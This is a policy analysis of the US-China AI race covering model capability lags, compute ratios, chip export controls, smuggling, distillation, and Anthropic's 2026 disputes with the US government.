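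Chinese models also tend to do worse on tests that their developers have not seen. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that DeepSeek V4 performed worse in CAISI's private testing than in DeepSeek's own technical report. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also licenses chip exports, so it has some stake in the results. But Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Kimi K3, and the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the newest American models at cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model trained on a stronger model's answers may learn to imitate good answers to familiar questions without learning to solve unfamiliar ones. Mowshowitz thinks K3 is "somewhat distilled" and likely to do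 worse in practical use than its scores suggest.

Finally, most estimates compare only released models. According to the forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, Anthropic was running Claude Mythos Preview internally by February 2026. The commenter calculated that Chinese models were less than two months behind when only released models were counted, and about six months behind when Mythos was included. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and Anthropic says these companies have begun to keep their best models proprietary. Unreleased models matter little to a company's customers, but a government deciding how long its developers could slow down without losing their lead would need to know about them, and outsiders have little evidence.

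CAISI's estimate of eight months seems a better guide to general ability in spring 2026 than Epoch's estimate of four, because CAISI's tests included unseen questions, which are harder to train for. The best recent figure for a single field is also more than four months. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

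### The compute ratio

Since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one, according to Bogaart and colleagues. These figures are based on where the chips are, and Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, so their real disadvantage may be smaller.

Anthropic's May 2026 paper gives a higher figure, forecasting that America would have "roughly 11 times more compute" than China's AI sector. The forecast applies only if the United States tightens China's access to American computing power, so the figure should not be quoted as the current position. Anthropic credits it to "one study" that it does not name in the text. It also does not say which year the figure refers to, or whether it covers all the chips in use or only new ones, which can change such ratios a great deal.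 If the American share stayed at 72 per cent, China's would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 6.5 per cent to produce a ratio of eleven, which is a plausible result of tighter controls.

The gap between individual companies can be much larger than the gap between the two countries. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American developer has the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times what DeepSeek has. Chan reports that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone.

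The compute ratio can also be expressed as a lag. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If the American stock has grown at about that rate, China now has as much compute as the United States had a little over two years ago. Chinese models, however, are less than a year behind American ones.

The United States' large lead in compute has so far produced only a modest lead in models. Smuggled chips, rented data centres and distillation explain part of the difference, as does efficient engineering. Chinese developers rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" designs, which activate only a fraction of a model's parameters for each piece of text. They also compress models by storing the parameters less precisely. Raising the compute ratio from seven to eleven would therefore not by itself add a predictable number of months to the lead in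 models.

### Adoption, energy and open-weight models

China is stronger in areas other than building the best model. Its companies make the open-weight models that developers download most, and some American firms build on them, such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chan thinks American robotics firms may struggle to match that output even where their software is better.

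China also has many more labs near the frontier than the United States does. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. In less than two years, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax have each had the best Chinese model on some measure. An American policy that cripples one of them may therefore do little to increase China's overall lag.

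China is far ahead in electricity. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, up from the 429 that OpenAI had reported for 2024, and over four years it built the equivalent of the whole American grid. These figures somewhat overstate China's lead, because about 80 per cent of the 2025 additions were solar and wind, which on average produce well below their rated capacity. Spare electricity cannot replace missing chips, but it helps Chinese companies use inferior ones, because they can link many together and accept the higher power consumption.

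China's price advantage is less secure than it was. In July, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* would have seemed a fair summary of the contest, with Chinese models a little weaker and drastically cheaper. By December, Huxiu found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Customers may still choose an open-weight model to modify it or to keep their data on their own machines.

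### What a month of lead is worth

METR, the AI testing organisation, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. If the trailing country improves at the same rate, each additional 3.6 months of lead doubles the ratio between the two countries' task lengths.

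| Lead | Ratio of task lengths | Follower's task length when the leader reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 22 hours |
| 6 months | about 3 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | about 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | about 100 | 16 minutes |

The last row assumes that the recent pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, will hold for two years, but it did not hold over the previous 20 months. The figure grew roughly 27-fold between March 2025, when it was about an hour, and November 2026. Doubling every 3.6 months would have produced 47-fold growth. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but a 24-month lead could easily be worth less than the table implies.

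A hundredfold difference in task length also doesn't mean a hundredfold difference in power. METR's tasks are mostly software problems, and a model that can work reliably for only three hours may still finish a three-day project if people divide it into pieces and check the results. On Epoch's index, which rises by a steady number of points a year, the same 24-month gap would be 28 points.

Some abilities matter mainly once a model is good enough. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied security patches that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. American models were months ahead at cybersecurity, but that lead would not protect anyone running an unpatched browser. Conversely, if a small improvement let a model automate AI research, a few weeks' lead at that moment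 could be worth more than a year's lead at any other time.

### Whether a lead compounds

Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 depend on the lead growing. If Chinese models start six months behind, a 12-month gap two years later would mean that Chinese developers had taken 24 months to make the progress American developers made in 18. A 24-month gap would mean that they had made only six months' worth of American progress in two years, a quarter of the earlier American pace.

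Anthropic thinks this is possible because "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and it expects this feedback to strengthen as AI systems do more of the research. There are signs that they already do. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent, and that each OpenAI researcher now directs 5.7 working days of AI labour a day, up from half a day. These figures don't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result.

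The record up to the end of 2025 supports the sceptics. The United States had far more compute throughout, yet the Chinese lag fell from 14 months to about eight. A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments, because it knows which methods worked. It can also read published research, hire experienced people, and distil the leader's models. Interconnects describes Kimi K3 as the product of scaling up in known areas such as data, architecture and training environments, which takes skill and money but no secret breakthrough.

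Copying has limits, however. No Chinese model has led Epoch's index since 2023. Companies also cannot distil models they cannot use, so if American developers keep their best systems for internal research and release weaker ones, followers will have less to learn from unless they steal the models. AI systems also did much less of the research in 2024 and 2025 than they do now, so the fall in the lag during those years is not a fair test of how recursive self-improvement would affect it.

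Both sides can be partly right, because the lag in months can stay the same while the gap in capability grows and the lead becomes more useful. R1 appeared four months after the first American reasoning models, and Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release, but the gap on Epoch's index had roughly doubled from 4 points to 8. Mowshowitz makes the same point about K3, writing that "the months are denser now".

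Better data could settle much of this. Every few months, CAISI or another tester could give the same unpublished tests to the best models on both sides, including unreleased models if companies allowed it. If the compute ratio rose from seven to eleven and the lag did not change, the case for compounding would look weak. Developers could also publish how much AI assistance shortens the time between models of a given quality, instead of how many hours their agents work.

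The most informative date may be when a Chinese developer matches the April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview at cyberattacks. Three months after that model, Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models in this ability. If a Chinese model catches up before April 2027, the lag will have been under a year despite the American advantage in chips. Otherwise, Anthropic's 12-month lead will already exist in at least one field that governments care about.

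## Whether export controls preserve the lead

Chinese companies have roughly a seventh of America's AI computing power, yet their best models are less than a year behind. Anthropic attributes this to leaks in American export controls and thinks fixing them could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. The controls have almost certainly made it slower and more expensive for Chinese developers to train frontier models. It is less clear that they have stopped America's lead from shrinking, and the evidence that tighter controls would extend it to a year or two consists mostly of forecasts.

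### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for selling China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. The department also restricted the tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips that computed about as fast but exchanged data more slowly, and sold them to China legally for about a year. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s.

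In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange test, which ended those sales, and extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new limit. The H20 is slow at training, but its plentiful fast memory makes it useful for running finished models. The 2023 rule left two bigger gaps. A Chinese company could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent them from somebody else there or work through a front company registered in a third country.

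The Biden administration tried to narrow both gaps in January 2025 with the AI diffusion rule. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, which OpenAI wanted to redraw, and would also have controlled exports of some models' trained parameters. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the current controls, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months.

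The Trump administration twice changed its policy on what Nvidia could sell to China directly. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, for a 25 per cent share. This was by far the larger concession, because the H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20 by the measure in the Commerce Department's rules.

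Licensing H200 sales to China seems to have had less effect than either side expected. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still considers these licences case by case but that Nvidia has stopped selling the chip in China. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

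### Rented computing and the November rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could legally train on the best American chips if the chips were abroad and belonged to someone else, because export law covered the sale of chips but not their use over a network. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, is even more exposed to the change in the law. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers.

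The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security aimed to close this route with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know it will supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. An owner who already has the chips needs a licence before starting to supply such customers. Data centres that were already supplying them have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

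The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for diversion. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule makes it harder for designers with Chinese owners to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. It also formally repeals the diffusion rule, which the bureau notes was never enforced.

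The bureau defines "significant" by adding up the chips' ratings for total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is about 15,800. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined rating of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train R1's underlying model would total about 32 million. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover any serious attempt to train a frontier model at one site.

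A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips at each of several sites. The rule counts data centres together if their operators have networked them to share work, so small separate sites would be of little use for one big training run. The company could still use them to run finished models or smaller experiments, and Anthropic itself thinks much of the long-run advantage comes from experiments.

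The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, may be harder to police. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains language models. An inspector would have to establish whether a building full of identical chips was being used to run the recommender system or to train a language model.

McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says that the rule prohibits China from renting large quantities of restricted chips. This slightly overstates the rule, because the bureau will judge applications case by case and could approve them. The bureau's main threat against existing data centres is to restrict their future purchases, which should worry an operator that plans to expand but may not deter one that already has the chips it needs. McGuire,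 who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, also points out that American companies can still sell chips without a licence to Chinese firms located in the United States, including Aivres, an affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur.

### Smuggling

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also insisted that Nvidia had complied with the law, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never before acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

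In the largest documented case, which Anthropic cites, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If an eight-chip server cost about $300,000, a rough price for the period, that would be about 67,000 chips. These are charges, not convictions, and nobody knows how many other schemes went undetected.

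That many chips would add substantially to DeepSeek's stock, which the estimate cited by Huxiu puts at the equivalent of fewer than 50,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Even if each smuggled chip were only a third as powerful as a B300, the shipment would amount to more than two-fifths of that stock. It would add little to the stock of a leading American developer with the equivalent of 1.8 million B300s. The Supermicro case fits Amodei's January 2025 prediction that smugglers could move tens of thousands of chips but not millions. Smuggling on this scale could keep one or two Chinese developers near the frontier while barely changing the national totals.

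Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the hearing, got its chips more openly. McGuire, drawing on the New York Times, says a newly registered Singapore entity took over the company in November 2023, three weeks after the United States barred sales to Chinese-headquartered firms worldwide. Four days after the takeover, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers or experience running data centres. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. The sellers needed no licence because their customer was formally Singaporean.

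Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert American technology to China, which the company denies, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he now recognises that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

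Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire complains that Huang "could not, or would not" tell them. Any estimate of China's computing power depends on how many smuggled chips the analyst assumes, so the seven-to-one ratio could be too high or too low. Without knowing how many chips are smuggled, nobody can say how much a crackdown would reduce China's supply.

### Chipmaking equipment

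Controls on manufacturing tools matter more in the long run than controls on chips, because China could escape the chip controls by making enough good chips itself. ASML still sells China some of its older deep ultraviolet machines. Faisal reports that the company has told investors to expect about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China.

Lithography machines also need spare parts and regular servicing by the manufacturer's engineers. This gives the United States and its allies some control over machines they let China buy years ago, which is why Anthropic asks for limits on servicing as well as sales. Chinese factories also cannot yet make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and better lithography alone would not fix that.

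Equipment controls work slowly because a factory that installs a new machine may need years to produce good chips in volume. A ban passed in December 2026 would have little effect on the number of Chinese chips available in 2027, but it could matter a good deal by 2029. A government that expects powerful AI next year should therefore focus most on smuggling and rented data centres, while one that expects a longer contest should focus most on equipment controls.

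### The chip bills in the defence bill

Congress is close to writing several of these controls into law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. By 9 December all three were in the House's final text of the defence bill, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days.

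| Bill | What it would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months; address remote access; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Licences for the H200, one generation older |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Chips that smugglers have already moved |
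| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools, including those from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron; give allies 150 days to match American rules | Servicing that Washington chooses to permit |

The AI Overwatch Act would mostly stop the administration from loosening export rules further, since Blackwell chips are already banned. If the act became law this month, the guaranteed ban would last until about June 2028, halfway through the year in which Anthropic hopes to see a large and growing lead.

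McGuire says the MATCH Act would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, the most advanced deep ultraviolet type. During negotiations, lawmakers replaced its ban on servicing with a requirement to ask for permission.

The Chip Security Act is the bill aimed most directly at smuggling, and its value depends on details that the Commerce Department would settle later. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gave the department up to a year to require a security mechanism and let it choose among several, including location-checking software and "periodic" visits to the buyer. Rehman objects that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits. The objection is sound,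 though the department could arrange surprise inspections under the same wording. On its own initiative, Nvidia now requires many of the smaller cloud companies it supplies outside the United States to install software that lets auditors locate its chips.

### Distillation

Even perfect chip controls would not stop distillation, because a Chinese developer needs only an account with an American company to collect a stronger model's answers. Anthropic calls this systematic industrial espionage and says that Chinese experts admit its importance. It cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that the country's developers depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut that saves them from building their own supply of training data. Chinese companies can also use American models to assist their own research, which is harder to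 detect than distillation.

It is very uncertain how many months of progress Chinese developers gain from distillation. Anthropic says that curbing it could "materially extend" the American lead but gives no number. Chan thinks it explains only part of the quality of Chinese models. Kimi K3's weaker results on unfamiliar tests are consistent with heavy distillation, but also with training too hard for well-known benchmarks.

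Distillation is unlikely to bring a follower level with the newest American model, because a developer must gather a released model's answers and then train on them. It can keep the follower only a few months behind, which is roughly where Chinese developers have been. Distillation also requires computing power, and Anthropic argues that a Chinese laboratory with fewer chips would be less able to use what it copied. Controls on chips and on distillation may therefore reinforce each other, in which case their combined effect would differ from the sum of their separate effects.

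The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes how, by November 2026, the US government and American AI companies were both restricting Chinese developers' access. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to the November rule and how much to better detection of fraudulent accounts, because the restrictions coincided.

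### The case for selling chips to China

Supporters of selling more chips to China also want the United States to lead. Huang told the Senate that the United States does best "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", and that Americans should always get the best chips first and have more of them than anyone else. Selling previous-generation chips to China is compatible with both aims.

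The argument rests largely on software. Nvidia's position depends on both its chips and the software that engineers have written for them over many years. Chinese engineers who can buy Nvidia's products will keep adding to that software, while those who cannot will have to make Huawei's chips work, and will fix faults that Huawei could never have found alone. Huawei also gains customers who have no alternative, whose money pays for its next design, and its manufacturers learn to waste fewer chips with every batch. Because Chinese developers give away so many models, software tuned for Huawei's hardware could then spread to other countries.

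An embargo also uses up American leverage, because the government can threaten to cut off China's supply of chips only while that supply exists. Sales to China would also help pay for Nvidia's research, which benefits American developers first.

So far Huawei has not grown in the way this argument predicts. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. New AI computing capacity has been doubling about every nine months, or growing about 2.5 times a year. If Nvidia grows at that rate, Huawei's output could halve relative to Nvidia's and still rise by about a quarter. But at that pace Huawei would never catch up, and it could not come close to replacing the American chips that Chinese developers now use. The comparison leaves out other Chinese makers of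 AI chips, as well as American companies such as Google and Amazon that design their own.

These projections are based on plans that either company might fail to meet, and they end in 2027, so they can't refute a prediction about the 2030s. Huawei could stay far behind for five years and then, with a protected market and working factories, become the rival that Nvidia fears.

Anthropic also argues that Beijing was already paying for its own chip industry before the controls began. The Made in China 2025 plan and the national chip investment fund both came years earlier, so American sales would be unlikely to persuade China to stop developing its own chips. An executive at one of China's large cloud companies also dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. The executive, who has an obvious interest in being allowed to buy American chips, called the effect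 of getting them "huge, really huge." If that is right, Huawei could grow stronger even if Washington allowed the sales.

The argument about research money is currently weak. Nvidia's worldwide revenue passed $50 billion a quarter in 2025, so the $2.4 billion it now makes in China is less than 5 per cent of the total. It would earn much more there if the market were open. But if American and allied customers would buy every advanced chip that Nvidia can get made, a chip sold to China brings in little extra money and leaves one fewer for those customers.

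How one weighs these arguments depends mainly on how soon one expects AI to have large effects. Amodei expects it to transform the balance of power within a few years, in which case it hardly matters who makes the best chips in 2035. Someone who expects AI to spread through the economy over decades has good reason to worry more about a strong Huawei than about a Chinese model that arrives six months sooner. The companies' forecasts of very fast progress therefore support their views on chips as well as on safety.

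### Efficiency under scarcity

Another objection is that scarcity has taught Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. They have certainly become more efficient. If computing power alone determined model quality, China, with a seventh of America's supply, would be about two years behind, but the gap is smaller than that.

Anthropic replies that better algorithms multiply the value of computing power rather than replace it. That is plausible, but good ideas spread quickly, so American developers may not keep the benefit of the extra experiments their computing power allows for long.

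DeepSeek is the best-known example of Chinese efficiency, but according to American officials and press reports that Anthropic cites, it trained its latest model on American chips that the United States bans from sale to China. An outsider who assumed that DeepSeek had only legal chips would overestimate how efficient its engineers are.

### How much the controls add to the lag

Chinese executives' complaints are good evidence that export controls slow their laboratories down. Anthropic reports that leaders of top Chinese laboratories name a shortage of computing power as one of their main constraints, blame the controls for it, and worry about falling further behind. They have some reason to exaggerate, since they can blame a shortage for late products. But their complaints are more believable because they contradict Chinese officials and state media, who tend to call the controls futile.

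The new rule may also delay model releases. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. Faisal, again citing Reuters, reports that the company had hoped to finish it by the end of the year, and that the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can't be the only cause of the delay, because the model was already running late when the rule took effect.

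Moonshot's forecast is the most specific. In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to at least 12 if it lost all access to overseas computing. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027 instead of around January.

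It is harder to show that controls have kept the lag steady. While they were in force, the lag ranged from four to 14 months, and it was shorter at the end of 2025 than in the spring of 2024. It might have vanished if China had been free to buy chips, but there is no comparable case without export controls to test this against. The rules also tightened steadily while American spending grew enormously, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

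The difference in spending may explain much of the gap in computing power between the United States and China. According to Chan's figures, Alibaba planned to invest about $18 billion a year in AI, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026. That ratio of about nine to one is larger than the ratio in computing power between the two countries. Alibaba might well spend more if it could buy better chips, so the controls could be partly responsible for the spending gap too. But Anthropic itself says that Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to compete, and if so, they would trail in computing power even without controls.

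A lead of 12 to 24 months is well beyond any the controls have yet produced in general ability, except for a brief peak of 14 months in May 2024. Even Ahmed, writing after the November rule, warned of a lag of up to nine months. Kimi K3 was probably three to six months behind when it came out. If Moonshot released K4 six months late and the model was no better for the delay, it would be nine to 12 months behind at release, which only just reaches the bottom of Anthropic's range.

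A lasting slowdown would increase the lag more. If Moonshot kept taking 12 months to make six months' worth of progress, it would fall a further year behind over two years, leaving it 15 to 18 months behind by mid-2028. So Anthropic's target is arithmetically possible on Moonshot's own forecast. But that forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which the November rule does not impose, and Moonshot might use the extra time to make a bigger improvement. Other Chinese companies would also have to slow down by as much, because the national lag depends on China's most advanced developer. One company with a good supply of smuggled chips, or a licence from Washington, could keep the lag short.

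The next few model releases should help to settle whether export controls can widen the lag. If Moonshot keeps to its usual schedule and releases K4 around January 2027, that will prove little, because existing data centres have until 17 February to obtain licences and Moonshot may have finished training the model by then. Long gaps between releases at several Chinese companies later in 2027, with no matching slowdown in the United States, would be the first strong evidence that controls can do so.

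## Whether governments and allies will do their part

Export controls last only as long as governments want them to. Anthropic and OpenAI also need governments to approve power lines, arrest smugglers and negotiate with Beijing. The Trump administration wants to beat China as much as the two companies do, but it disagrees with them about how, and it spent much of 2026 fighting Anthropic in court. American allies restrict some of their own sales to China, but they have not formed anything like the coalition Amodei proposes.

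| What the plans need | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Steady chip policy | Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, resumed them, allowed the better H200, then restricted rented computing, all within 20 months |
| Enforcement | Prosecutors have charged alleged smugglers, but nobody knows how many chips got through |
| Power and permits | Faster federal permits for data centres, but fewer tax credits for wind and solar farms |
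| Protection of model weights | A promise of government help in 2025 |
| Legal room for companies to coordinate | No antitrust exemption or waiver |
| Diplomacy | A hotline with Beijing for AI incidents, but no allied agreement to share chips or pace development |

The government's policies on electricity conflict. In July 2025 President Trump signed a tax law that phases out credits for wind and solar farms, which are often the quickest power plants to build. Later that month he ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. A developer who needs a gigawatt within two years benefits from the faster permits but is hurt by the loss of the credits.

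Model weights, or trained parameters, need protection because a thief who copied them would not need the chips that trained the model. Under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, agencies would work with developers to guard against hackers and disloyal employees. In June 2026 Amodei went further, asking for compulsory security standards, regular mock attacks, and joint work with the government against the most capable attackers.

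### The politics of chip sales

Nvidia expected the April 2025 restriction on the H20 to cost it $5.5 billion in unsold stock and cancelled commitments, and Huang lobbied Trump in person against it. When the government relented in July, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. The government's 15 per cent share of the revenue then gave it a financial interest in sales that it had blocked four months earlier on grounds of national security.

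China's hold on rare earths mattered again that autumn. Washington had just extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, but it suspended the change for a year as part of a truce in which Beijing suspended new limits on rare-earth exports.

A government with car factories to supply can defend these bargains, but they make chip policy negotiable, and Anthropic's plan depends on that policy staying fixed. Amodei expects his measures to widen the American lead over three to five years, while Trump's term ends in January 2029. The chip bills that Congress has attached to the defence bill would help keep the policy fixed, because a president cannot trade away a statute as easily as a department's rule.

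### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that its models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

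In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It more often gives that label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, announced that it would no longer do business with companies using Anthropic's models. Emil Michael, its senior official for research and engineering, called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex".

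The department had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk. The restrictions cover the armed forces' own use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work, a narrower scope than Hegseth had announced.

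The quarrel did not end all cooperation. In mid-September, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) noted that American AI companies, including Anthropic, were still central to the government's adoption of advanced AI. But the plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* was for democracies to turn better AI into military superiority. In November, Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's index, yet the American military had stopped using its products. The Pentagon can buy from OpenAI or Google instead, so the military may lose little. The political damage to Anthropic is greater, because it needs the same government to enforce export controls and regulate its competitors.

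### Eighteen days offline

On 10 June 2026 Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous models, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Two days later the government in effect blocked two of his company's models.

Lutnick wrote to Amodei on 12 June that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any "foreign person", anywhere, including foreigners on its own staff. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 30 June.

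*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the order to Amazon. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. The letter went out after about 24 hours of scrambling. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and Rasser could not establish whether any third party had checked Amazon's findings.

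The legal basis was doubtful too. The department relied on a 2018 export law and on "deemed export" rules, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it. But when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity after the Pentagon dispute, but his argument does not depend on it. He argues that even if Amazon's researchers were right, officials had no trusted way to test their claim and no milder option than an emergency export order. He wants Congress to create a security review agency with limited emergency powers, protection from industry and political influence, and arrangements for allies to recognise its findings.

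The episode should worry people on both sides of the argument about pacing. Washington can stop a frontier model within a day, so the usual complaint that government is too slow for AI is only partly right. But Washington lacked a way of deciding when to do so. A developer that expects arbitrary treatment also has less reason to tell officials about problems it finds in its own models.

### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

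Trump responded to Amodei's September call for pacing with a series of posts declaring that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026) makes a fuller argument in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. A country can win either by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and Leavy thinks Amodei's plan endangers both. Amodei wants inspectors inside the laboratory, tests before release, and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. China already leads in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months, and developing countries are building on it.

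The point about open-weight models is a good one, since safety rules that assume a single owner would favour companies like Anthropic that keep their models closed. Whether slowing down also gives China the frontier depends on how long the slowdown lasts. The six-week delay Anthropic has offered can shorten the American lead by at most six weeks. But Amodei has said he would like researchers to have an extra year or two, and most estimates in 2026 put the whole lead at three to nine months. If American developers slowed down for a year and China did not, the critics would be right. Amodei answers that export controls would slow China at the same time, which makes his plan depend even more on a chip policy that Washington keeps changing.

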